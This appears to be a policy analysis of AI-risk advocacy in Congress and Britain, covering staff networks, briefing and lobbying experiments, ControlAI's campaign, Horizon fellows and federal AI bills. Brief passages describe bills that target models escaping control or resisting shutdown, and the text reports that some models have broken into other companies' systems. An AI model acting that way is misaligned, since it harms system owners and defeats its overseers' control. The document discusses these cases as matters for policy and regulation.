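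Members who had shared staff were slightly more alike in legislative effectiveness and in how they voted. Legislative effectiveness scores reflect how many bills a member introduces and how far those bills get. The average is about 1, and the highest in the period was 18.7. When two members had shared a chief of staff or another senior aide, an extra point on one member's score went with an extra 0.043 points on the other's. Including legislative assistants and other policy staff cut that figure to 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. In voting records, sharing senior aides alone made no measurable difference, but with policy staff included the figure was 0.028 and reliably above zero. Party, district and members' other characteristics explained roughly 90 percent of the variation in votes, which left little for staff to explain.

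Even these small effects may not come from staff influence. Montgomery and Nyhan also looked at members who would later share a senior aide but hadn't yet. If aides cause the similarity, these members should have been no more alike than any others. The estimate for them was 0.027, with a margin of error that included both zero and the original 0.043, so some offices may hire from others that already resemble them. In the Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico houses, members who shared personal staff did not consistently vote more alike than other members.

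A Horizon fellow does roughly the work of a legislative assistant, so the finding on votes is the more relevant one, but Congress seldom votes on AI. Fellows are supposed to matter more in drafting and advancing bills, where only senior aides had a detectable effect. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2018) links experienced staff to more legislation, mostly for committee chairs and the most junior members. A fellow straight from a laboratory lacks that experience, which fits the argument that the benefits of placing fellows come mainly through the jobs they take later.

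The employment records also support Horizon's practice of placing fellows with both parties. Fewer than 50 of nearly 13,000 senior and policy aides worked for members of both parties, so a fellow who stays in Congress will almost always take what they know to another office in the same party.

### Whom senior staff hear from

For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018), Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed chiefs of staff and legislative directors in August 2016. In total, 101 people in 91 offices answered, a 9.6 percent response rate, and Democratic offices were somewhat overrepresented. The staffers guessed what share of people in their state or district supported each of five policies, and the researchers compared the guesses with polling estimates for the same places.

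Staffers guessed poorly on all five. For example, 91 percent underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78 percent underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide emissions. Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups for information guessed less accurately. This correlation doesn't show that the groups caused the errors, since they may concentrate on offices that already think as they do. But in an experiment within the survey, staffers treated letters from businesses as more representative of their constituents than letters from ordinary constituents.

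A second experiment estimated how many staffers had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution. Staffers wouldn't readily admit this, so it was run as a list experiment. Some respondents saw a list of harmless statements, and others saw the same list plus the statement about contributions. Respondents reported only how many statements applied to them, not which ones. The difference between the two groups' averages implied that about 45 percent had changed their opinion, though this figure is very rough because so few respondents saw each list.

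None of the five policies was about AI, but senior staff misjudged voters' views even on guns and the minimum wage, which the parties had argued over for years. Staff are unlikely to do better on superintelligence, so a group that brings a sound poll of the district may well tell the office something new.

Forty-nine percent of the Democratic staffers said information from unions was extremely or very important to their advice, compared with 7 percent of the Republicans. The American Federation of Teachers' support for the Guardrails Alliance should therefore help the alliance a good deal with next year's Democratic majority, but very little with the Republican senators whose votes an AI bill would need.

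### Telling mayors about research

The best evidence that a briefing can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment at a 2016 convention for incoming mayors. They invited 881 of 1,818 mayors, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session about research on a simple policy, sending people letters reminding them to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of the invited mayors came. When surveyors telephoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, 32 percent of towns in the uninvited group were using such reminders. Attending the session raised the chance that a town used them by about 10 percentage points.

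The researchers reached that figure by comparing all the mayors they had invited with all those they hadn't, and attributing the whole difference, about four points, to the 38 percent of invitees who attended. Comparing attendees with those who stayed away would have been misleading, because younger and university-educated mayors were more likely to come, and keener ones presumably were too. The true effect of attending could be anywhere from zero to about 20 points.

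Tax officials whose mayors had attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information seems to have spread within the town hall. In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, participants gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn what a study had found. About a quarter of those who learned a result didn't change their estimate.

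The reminder letters were easy to adopt because they were cheap, met little objection, and could be ordered by the mayor alone. A legislative assistant convinced by an AI briefing still has to convince the legislative director, the member, a committee and 60 senators. The mayors also heard the findings at an event run by their own national association, and Hjort and colleagues warn that other messengers may get a different reception. The result probably carries over best to small requests, such as more money for government testing of frontier models, and hardly at all to a ban on superintelligence.

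### What donors and constituents get

In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group, emailed 191 House offices, all of the same party, to ask for half-hour meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. About a dozen local people would attend each meeting, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) randomly chose a third of the offices to receive emails that described the visitors as donors. The emails to the other offices described them as constituents.

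| Whom the visitors could meet | Offices told "constituents" (127) | Offices told "campaign donors" (64) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The member | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The member or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Either of them, or a legislative director or deputy chief of staff | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Donors were hardly more likely than constituents to get a meeting, but much more likely to get one with someone senior. The counts are small (12.5 percent of 64 offices is eight), but a gap that size would seldom arise by chance. The emails didn't even imply that the visitors had given to the member they were asking to meet.

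It is much less clear whether the meetings achieved anything. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and several of them had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman say that nine is too few to tell whether access affects cosponsorship. The experiment suggests that the hundreds of donations from Anthropic and OpenAI employees may help both sides meet chiefs of staff, but it does not suggest that either side will get its way in those meetings.

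The largest effects come from constituents. Bergan's *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (2015) describes an experiment on phone calls to legislators that he ran with Rick Cole of Michigan State University. Legislators who got at least one call from a constituent asking them to support a bill were 11 to 12 percent more likely to do so, regardless of their party or how competitive their district was. Bergan's *Contacting your legislator* estimates that constituents' emails in favour of smoke-free workplaces raised New Hampshire legislators' support on critical votes by 20 percentage points. Jeff Smith, a former Missouri state senator, found that campaign contributions had no statistically significant effect on policy outcomes, while constituents' contacts seemed to have a substantial one.

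This favours the view that offices respond to pressure, particularly from voters, but the finding may not carry over to Congress. A member of New Hampshire's lower house represents about 3,500 people and a US representative about 760,000. Five emails about one bill could be the most a New Hampshire legislator hears on it all year. *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that recommends such campaigns to effective altruists, accepts that members of Congress get more mail than state legislators. Both of Bergan's experiments also concerned bills that legislators were about to decide on, whereas most AI bills in Congress never get that far.

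Congressional offices generally log every call, letter and email by subject and position, senior staffers told Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues in interviews. The tallies often feed into voting recommendations and weekly meetings where the member sets priorities. Many of these tallies must therefore have included some of the 200,000 messages that ControlAI has helped people send. The messages may count for less than the same number of letters once did, because an email takes almost no effort to send and is no longer proof that the sender cares very much.

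### ControlAI's 125 signatures

The most detailed assessment of briefings about AI covers ControlAI's work in Britain. lgonza and a co-author posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum this year. By 5 May, 125 parliamentarians had signed the group's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time advisers had done most of this work in 16 months.

ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures from politicians. The assessment estimates that 48.5 percent of the meetings produced a signature. This is lower than the simple ratio of signatures to meetings, nearly four in five, because it excludes politicians who signed without a meeting or before it started, and those who already supported the campaign. At the estimated rate, meetings account for about 78 of the signatures. Emails from the public account for only five to ten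 more, so quite a few politicians may have signed when ControlAI simply asked them to.

The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns to judge whether 125 is a lot, and concludes that ControlAI was "among the fastest and most resource-efficient". The table shows the three most useful comparisons, and its last column is calculated by division.

| Campaign | Support won | Time | MPs per year |
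| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians, about 47 of them MPs | 16 months | 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for an EU referendum | 87 MPs | About a year | 87 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year and Zero Hour about 45, if everyone who signed is counted. Among MPs alone, who have to face voters, the two gained supporters at the same rate and the other campaigns were much faster. lgonza and the co-author reply that the others had a head start. Parliament had already declared a climate emergency before Zero Hour began, and 61 percent of the public wanted an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about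 extinction from AI.

The assessment's rating of ControlAI's request as "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour's, is harder to defend, because Zero Hour asks politicians to back a particular bill and ControlAI's statement doesn't mention one. The authors also disclose a conflict of interest. They belong to the Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft.

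The politicians who accepted a meeting were probably more interested to begin with, like the staffers who answered Orpheus in 2023, so the speed of ControlAI's results doesn't show that it persuaded them. The assessment says the 125 signatories are 8.9 percent of all British parliamentarians, so there are about 1,400 in total. Suppose that 5 percent of these, or 70 people, would have signed if simply sent the statement and asked, and that all 70 took a meeting. ControlAI would then have recorded a success in 70 of its 160 meetings, or 44 percent, without changing anyone's mind. Leaving out existing supporters doesn't fix this, because these 70 would have said nothing in public beforehand.

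ControlAI probably caused most of the signatures in one sense, since hardly anyone else was asking for them. But a donor needs to know whether the briefing or the request persuaded politicians to sign. If the request was enough, a well-written email could replace most of the 18 advisers ControlAI would like to hire for Congress. To find out, ControlAI would need to compare politicians who are offered a briefing with others who get only the same statement and request. It would have to assign them at random, because otherwise its staff would naturally offer briefings to those who seemed more likely to sign. The group not offered briefings would also help show how many politicians changed their minds on their own as AI filled the news.

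An amendment from March is better evidence than the success rate. Alex Sobel, an MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the group's input, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The text would probably not exist in that form without ControlAI. But the Commons had not considered it when the assessment appeared, and governments ignore many backbench amendments. ControlAI has also had little contact with the ministers who would decide. Official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

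### Judging the fellowships

Horizon's best-known results are its placement and retention rates. Founders Pledge put both at 100 percent when Horizon had placed a little over 50 fellows, meaning that every fellow had found a host and everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. The placement rate shows that offices will take a qualified person for free, and the retention rate shows that Horizon picks people who want this kind of career. Neither rate measures what an office did differently because a fellow was there. The Washington contacts Founders Pledge interviewed vouched for Horizon's skill at finding good positions, which is different from what fellows achieved in them.

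Horizon could measure its fellowship's effect on careers by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. If 60 percent of them were also working in policy three years later, the fellowship would have changed the careers of at most about 40 percent of fellows.

The effect on offices is harder to measure. As with Senator Banks and China, an office that asks for an AI fellow probably cares about AI already and would produce more AI bills than other offices anyway. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* explains that studies of congressional staffing usually lack a control group, because cuts tend to hit the whole chamber at once. It avoids this problem by using an unusual case from 1995, when Congress abolished the legislative service organisations, groups of members with their own staff. It estimates what the groups' leaders lost along with those staff.

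Horizon's own records may allow a similar comparison. If, as Horizon says, most fellows get several offers, they usually turn down at least one office that wanted them. Someone could compare the AI bills, letters and hearing questions that the chosen and rejected offices produce over the next two years. The test would be imperfect because fellows presumably choose the office where they expect to get more done, and the rejected office may hire somebody else. It would also need several years' fellows, because the Washington Examiner found only 15 who had worked in congressional offices.

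### A trial for the new Congress

Briefings are much easier to test, and the new Congress in January would be a good time to start. A trial could work like this:

1. Set aside party leaders and the heads of the main committees, since no advocate would agree to ignore them. Sort the other 500 or so offices into pairs that match on party, committee and past work on AI.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. Offer one office a briefing between February and June, and make the other wait until 2028. Send both the same short email asking the member to cosponsor a particular bill.
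3. Say in advance what will count as success: cosponsoring that bill, signing a letter, asking about AI at a hearing. Have somebody who doesn't know which offices got the offer do the counting.
4. Compare all the offices that got the offer with all those that didn't, as Hjort and colleagues did, including the ones that said no.

If 10 percent of the waiting offices cosponsored the bill and 20 percent of those offered a briefing did, a trial of this size would detect the difference about nine times in ten. But perhaps only half the offices would accept a briefing. If a briefing doubled the rate among those that accepted, the rate for all the offices offered one would be 15 percent, and the trial would detect that difference only about four times in ten. It would therefore be wise to run the trial with several bills, or over two Congresses.

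The trial could also test whether a briefing has more effect when voters are applying pressure, by having constituents call half of the offices in each group, as they did in Michigan. Experiments in state legislatures haven't shown that policy expertise by itself reliably changes what legislators do, which is a reason to test it in combination with calls. They also show that such trials are practical. In one series of four, working lobbyists agreed to approach legislators whom researchers had picked at random, on bills that were already moving through the legislature.

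The trial would still make briefings look less effective than they are, because aides talk to each other and a member who takes up the bill will ask colleagues to support it, including some in the waiting group. Other groups and the AI companies would also keep briefing everyone, so the trial would measure the effect of one more briefing rather than of briefings in general.

Advocates who believe that everyone could die may also hate leaving half of Congress unbriefed until 2028, but most offices will have to wait even without a trial. lgonza and the co-author estimate that reaching about 90 congressional offices took ControlAI the equivalent of 1.2 staff working for nine months. At that pace, the trial's 250 briefings in five months would take about five times as many people, so several groups would have to share the work.

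## What government has adopted, and how much of it binds

No federal statute specifically requires the developer of a frontier model to guard against catastrophic risk. Successive administrations have asked developers to share their models, submit to tests and hire auditors, and for just under 15 months a presidential order made some of them report their largest training runs. Federal action on AI models has thus been limited and largely non-binding. Controls on AI chips do bind, and companies have needed a licence to sell them to China since 2022. Advocates have also influenced policy by helping to stop a law.

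The table lists the main federal outcomes in date order. Its last column covers AI-risk groups and the think tanks and fellows their donors funded.

| Measure | What it asks, and of whom | Binding? | Status in December 2026 | Tie to AI-risk groups or their donors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China | Yes | In force, much amended | Former CSET staff held relevant White House jobs |
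| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Makers of advanced models would need a licence | No | Never became law | A fellow in Blumenthal's office |
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Developers had to report large training runs and safety tests | In part | Revoked in January 2025 | RAND's reported help with drafting |
| AI Safety Institute, November 2023 | Developers could let the government test their models | No | Renamed in June 2025 | A well-known AI-risk researcher led its safety work |
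| Senate AI roadmap, May 2024 | Committees should consider a list of ideas | No | Produced no safety law | Fellows in sponsors' offices |
| Senate vote on state AI laws, July 2025 | Nothing new; states kept their powers | Left state laws in force | Later attempts at preemption have not passed | Part of a broad coalition |
| Defence act for 2026, December 2025 | The Pentagon must set up a committee on advanced AI | On the Pentagon only | Law | Unclear |
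| Security review, June to August 2026 | Developers may show the government models before release | No | Running, with secret standards | Companies helped to draft it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six chief executives agreed to measures such as outside audits | No | Signed | Unclear |
| Rule on overseas data centres, November 2026 | Some suppliers of computing power to Chinese firms need a licence | Yes | In force | Unclear |

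### Chips, where the rules do bind

The Commerce Department published its chip controls on 7 October 2022. Companies needed a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips, or equipment for making advanced chips there. A year later the department widened the rules, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just under the limits.

These controls are the strongest candidate for a binding policy that resulted from placing people in government. Jason Matheny left CSET in 2021 for a White House post on technology and national security, and Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan went from CSET to the National Security Council's staff. Khan had already written papers for CSET on how the United States and its allies could use their lead in chipmaking equipment, and he was working in the White House by the time the rule was issued. No fellow in a congressional office has been linked as clearly to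 a binding policy.

It is much harder to show that the rule depended on them. Matheny had moved to RAND three months before it came out. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressed the Netherlands to keep its most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so policy was moving toward such controls before CSET's people arrived. The official reasons for the controls were China's military modernisation and human rights abuses, not loss of control over AI. The CSET alumni probably made the controls better designed, and perhaps earlier, than they would otherwise have been. That is much less than causing the policy, but it would still be a substantial return on Open Philanthropy's grants.

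The strictness of a licensing rule also depends on the officials who grant the licences. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the company's H200 chip. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

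Congress is now close to removing some of this discretion. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has yet to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

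- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips on the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It also has provisions against Chinese firms using such chips remotely in other countries' data centres.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips, or monitor stocks of them, so that they don't end up in China.
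- The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking tools that firms such as the Dutch company ASML can sell there. Negotiators softened it, so these firms would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China but would not face an outright ban.

The Overwatch bill has changed a good deal. As introduced, it gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Lau and colleagues describe a November version that would have made the ban on the most advanced chips permanent.

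Last year Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence bill at the same stage. Banks says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to do it. This year's bills survived after a spy scandal around Huang turned much of both parties against the company.

Even if the bills pass, they will restrict what China can buy but not what American developers can train, including dangerous models. Wiblin thinks tighter controls would give America more leverage if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China, which is plausible.

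### Licensing, closed-door forums and a roadmap

Licensing was the most ambitious proposal for AI models in Congress in 2023. In September Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, published a framework under which an independent body would license the makers of sophisticated general-purpose models. It was an outline, not a bill, and Congress never voted on it. Blumenthal had a fellow in his office, but this is only weak evidence that placing fellows influenced the framework, since Sam Altman had already proposed licensing in public.

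The two senators' current bill would require less. It would have the Energy Department set up a programme to test advanced AI and evaluate dangers including loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

Between September and December 2023, Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young held nine private sessions, called the AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from company executives, academics, unions and campaigners. One of the last was about "doomsday scenarios", so AI-risk advocates got a hearing at the highest level of the Senate. In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap that asked committees to consider laws on a long list of subjects. Its most concrete proposal was $32 billion a year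 for AI research and development outside defence.

In the roadmap, the senators mostly proposed spending and left the difficult questions to committees that didn't resolve them. One might have expected firm proposals on frontier models if the Horizon fellows in three of those four offices had been steering policy. The fellows may have improved the passages on catastrophic risk, but those passages imposed no duty on anyone.

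### RAND and Biden's executive order

Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Most of it told federal agencies what to do about subjects such as civil rights, immigration and government purchasing. But one part used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to put duties on companies. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and the results of safety tests. It didn't have to pass the tests or wait for permission.

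In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft the order, including its reporting duties. The story relied on an AI researcher who knew about the drafting and on the recording of the RAND meeting where Matheny claimed that RAND's analyses had informed an executive action.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the chip controls, because it connects an organisation that Open Philanthropy was funding to particular provisions. But "informed" can mean anything from supplying the text to answering a few questions. The White House was also moving in this direction before the order. In July 2023 it got leading AI companies to promise outside testing of their models, and a duty to report test results was a natural next step.

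Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Placing people in government had helped to produce binding rules in months, without the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, but the next president could also revoke them on his own. Some of RAND's work may have outlasted the order, though. California's law on frontier AI and the main bill now before the House both use the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

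### A safety institute without powers

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no power to regulate AI developers. Paul Christiano, who became the institute's head of AI safety, had direct ties to the AI-risk community. He was a former OpenAI researcher and had founded a nonprofit to study how to keep advanced AI under control. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to new models before and after release.

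In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on security and American competitiveness. Unlike the binding reporting duty, the agency has outlasted the executive order under which it developed. It tests models only when their developers agree, which makes it easier for a new administration to accept.

The center's weakness showed this August, when the White House was setting up its own review of frontier models. OpenAI asked the administration to give Commerce's AI safety specialists a central role in any cybersecurity testing, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). A statutory regulator wouldn't have needed a company to request its involvement. Wiblin thinks the center is the likely home for any future regulation and that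 Congress should try to fund it properly through a bill the president can't easily veto.

### Keeping state laws in force

The moratorium on state AI laws reached the Senate in 2025 as part of Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House had passed in May. This kind of budget bill needs only a simple majority there, so opponents couldn't filibuster it. Large technology companies and venture investors wanted the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, unions and child-safety groups opposed it, and so did ARI, Encode and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

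The 99–1 vote on 1 July to strike the moratorium made senators' opposition look stronger than it was, because even Ted Cruz voted with the majority once his deal with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. AI-risk groups deserve some credit for helping to organise the opposition. But governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and Republican senators usually listen to Republican governors.

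The industry and its allies kept trying to preempt state AI laws. House Republican leaders looked for a way to do so in the defence bill late in 2025 but failed. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge those laws in court, although the order can't repeal them by itself. In March, Blackburn published a discussion draft that would preempt state laws, according to ethanelasky.

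In June the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Trahan and Obernolte, proposed a narrower version that would have preempted state laws on how developers build AI models. The preemption would have lasted three years and left states free to regulate how people use the models. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

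By November, Trahan was working on a text that would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. Eighteen months earlier, the main proposal had been a ten-year ban on state regulation. The National Law Review now considers preemption by Congress "far less likely".

Helping to keep Congress from overriding state AI laws is probably the most valuable thing AI-risk groups have achieved there. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on frontier AI. As long as Congress doesn't override them, the developers they cover have legal duties, even though the federal government has imposed none.

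### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

The attempt to add preemption to the defence bill failed, but the final act, which Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee is to study where advanced AI is heading, including systems that might match people across most tasks, and propose how the department should evaluate, adopt and govern them. The previous year's act stated a policy that AI should not weaken human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

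Both provisions are legally binding, but only on the military. A company training a frontier model has no duty to the steering committee and may never have contact with it.

### The August review and the September accord

Trump signed an order on 2 June asking AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Officials finished the testing framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework includes tests of how well a model can hack.

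Companies don't have to take part, publish the results or say whether they participated. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". The standards remain secret. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, asked the White House to publish them, and one of its staff argued that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

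The review may be less voluntary than it looks. 10News' *White House to meet with top AI companies*, a CNN story, says the administration had also taken steps to delay or prevent the release of advanced models for safety reasons. After a dispute over the safeguards in Anthropic's models, the administration had earlier declared the company a "supply chain risk", which barred the military and its contractors from using its products. A company with government contracts might reasonably hesitate to decline an invitation. This gives officials power over developers, but outsiders cannot check how they use it, and a company that loses favour has less protection than it would under a published rule.

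10News reports that the White House worked with the major AI companies to draft the order and framework. AI-risk groups may have influenced it only indirectly, if at all, by making the subject hard to ignore.

The accord of 29 September is weaker still. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang signed it with Trump, who has encouraged the industry to police itself. According to AP, it mostly covered voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, but left open the possibility of later regulation. Less than two weeks earlier, ARI and its allies had asked the Senate to make independent audits a legal requirement. Under the accord, a company could go back on its promise and drop its auditor without breaking the law.

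### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed attempt to turn these promises into duties. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors, two from each party. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
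| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million, and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
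| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion, and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Retain a government-licensed verifier to assess safety continuously |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that the top tier contains roughly five companies.

*The FRONTIER Act* (Lori Trahan's office, 2026) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping someone make or release a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The bill excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere.

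A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. The verifiers would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. A model with a real chance of causing mass deaths could pass this ordinary cost-benefit test if its benefits looked large enough. People who think AI could kill everyone may find that test hard to accept.

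A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary could renew a final order only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The maximum penalty for most other breaches would be $1 million a day.

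Two details could reduce the bill's force. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but apparently not lower them, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing, Commerce might need a new law to cover them. The bill would also make these emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration couldn't quietly pressure a developer to delay a release on those grounds, as this one seems to have done. It would have to justify the restriction in writing and, if challenged, in court.

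### Who shaped the bill

Advocates' influence is easier to see in the FRONTIER Act than in anything Congress has passed. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit, says it developed and championed the independent verification model that the bill uses. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute had worried about the June draft but praised the July bill's stronger auditing and narrower preemption "after substantial engagement and feedback". Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the bill. Capitol Releases carries both statements.

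*Congress moves at tech pace* objected that the June draft set its thresholds by revenue alone, so a rich laboratory with nothing to sell could train a frontier model without facing any requirements. The July bill closed that gap. The sponsors may have made the change without reading the post, since others could easily have noticed the same flaw.

All of these people have some interest in saying that consultation worked, and sponsors tend to thank everyone involved. Still, the text changed in the ways they had asked for within seven weeks. That supports the view that briefing offices can improve a bill when its sponsors already want one, though it does not show that anyone can get the bill passed.

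The wording of bills can also hurt AI-risk groups. ethanelasky, who works on AI safety, heard from people involved in writing bills that some drafts would require verifiers to be for-profit companies, or bar them from taking money from funders connected to AI laboratories. Such rules could exclude METR and Apollo, two nonprofits that many in the field consider the best evaluators. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic could disqualify any group that Coefficient Giving funds. ethanelasky can't name the people or show the drafts, so it is hard to know how serious the proposals are. But the underlying concern about conflicts of interest is reasonable, and critics raised the same concern about Horizon in 2023.

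The bill has not moved far. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Kelley reported in August that one cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a September markup and new wording on keeping AI systems contained (*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September, Obernolte was still hoping for a November hearing.

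Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting the bill. The new version would weaken the preemption, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without him. More AI-risk groups could support her version, but it would lack the Republican whose backing made the bill bipartisan.

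### Kill switches, the Senate draft and a ban

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a technical means of shutting them down, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. This would work best while a model runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer's switch won't stop a stolen copy running somewhere else.

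Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a milder bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would leave the company in control of the kill switch. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which works only if no senator objects. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would cause more delay. Paul's concern about scope is fair if the bill's wording is that broad, but a definition could address it.

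Senate Majority Leader John Thune is working with Klobuchar and Commerce Committee chairman Cruz on a bill that grew out of one he and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that drafts would make AI companies legally responsible for reducing the harms their models cause. The sponsors had not released the text by mid-September, and ethanelasky still listed it as a draft in November. The bill did not get a vote, although it had the strongest sponsors of any AI bill this year.

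The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act from Sanders and Casar is the most far-reaching proposal. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the criteria in the bill's definition include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured computer systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. Some models have already broken into other companies' systems, so if meeting any one criterion were enough, the bill would cover some of today's AI, and a company might have to withdraw a product it already sells.

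The next table shows the status of each of these bills. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

| Bill | Who would hold the main power | How far it has got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Department | Introduced in the House; no floor vote |
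| AI Emergency Button Act | The companies | Paul blocked the attempt to fast-track it |
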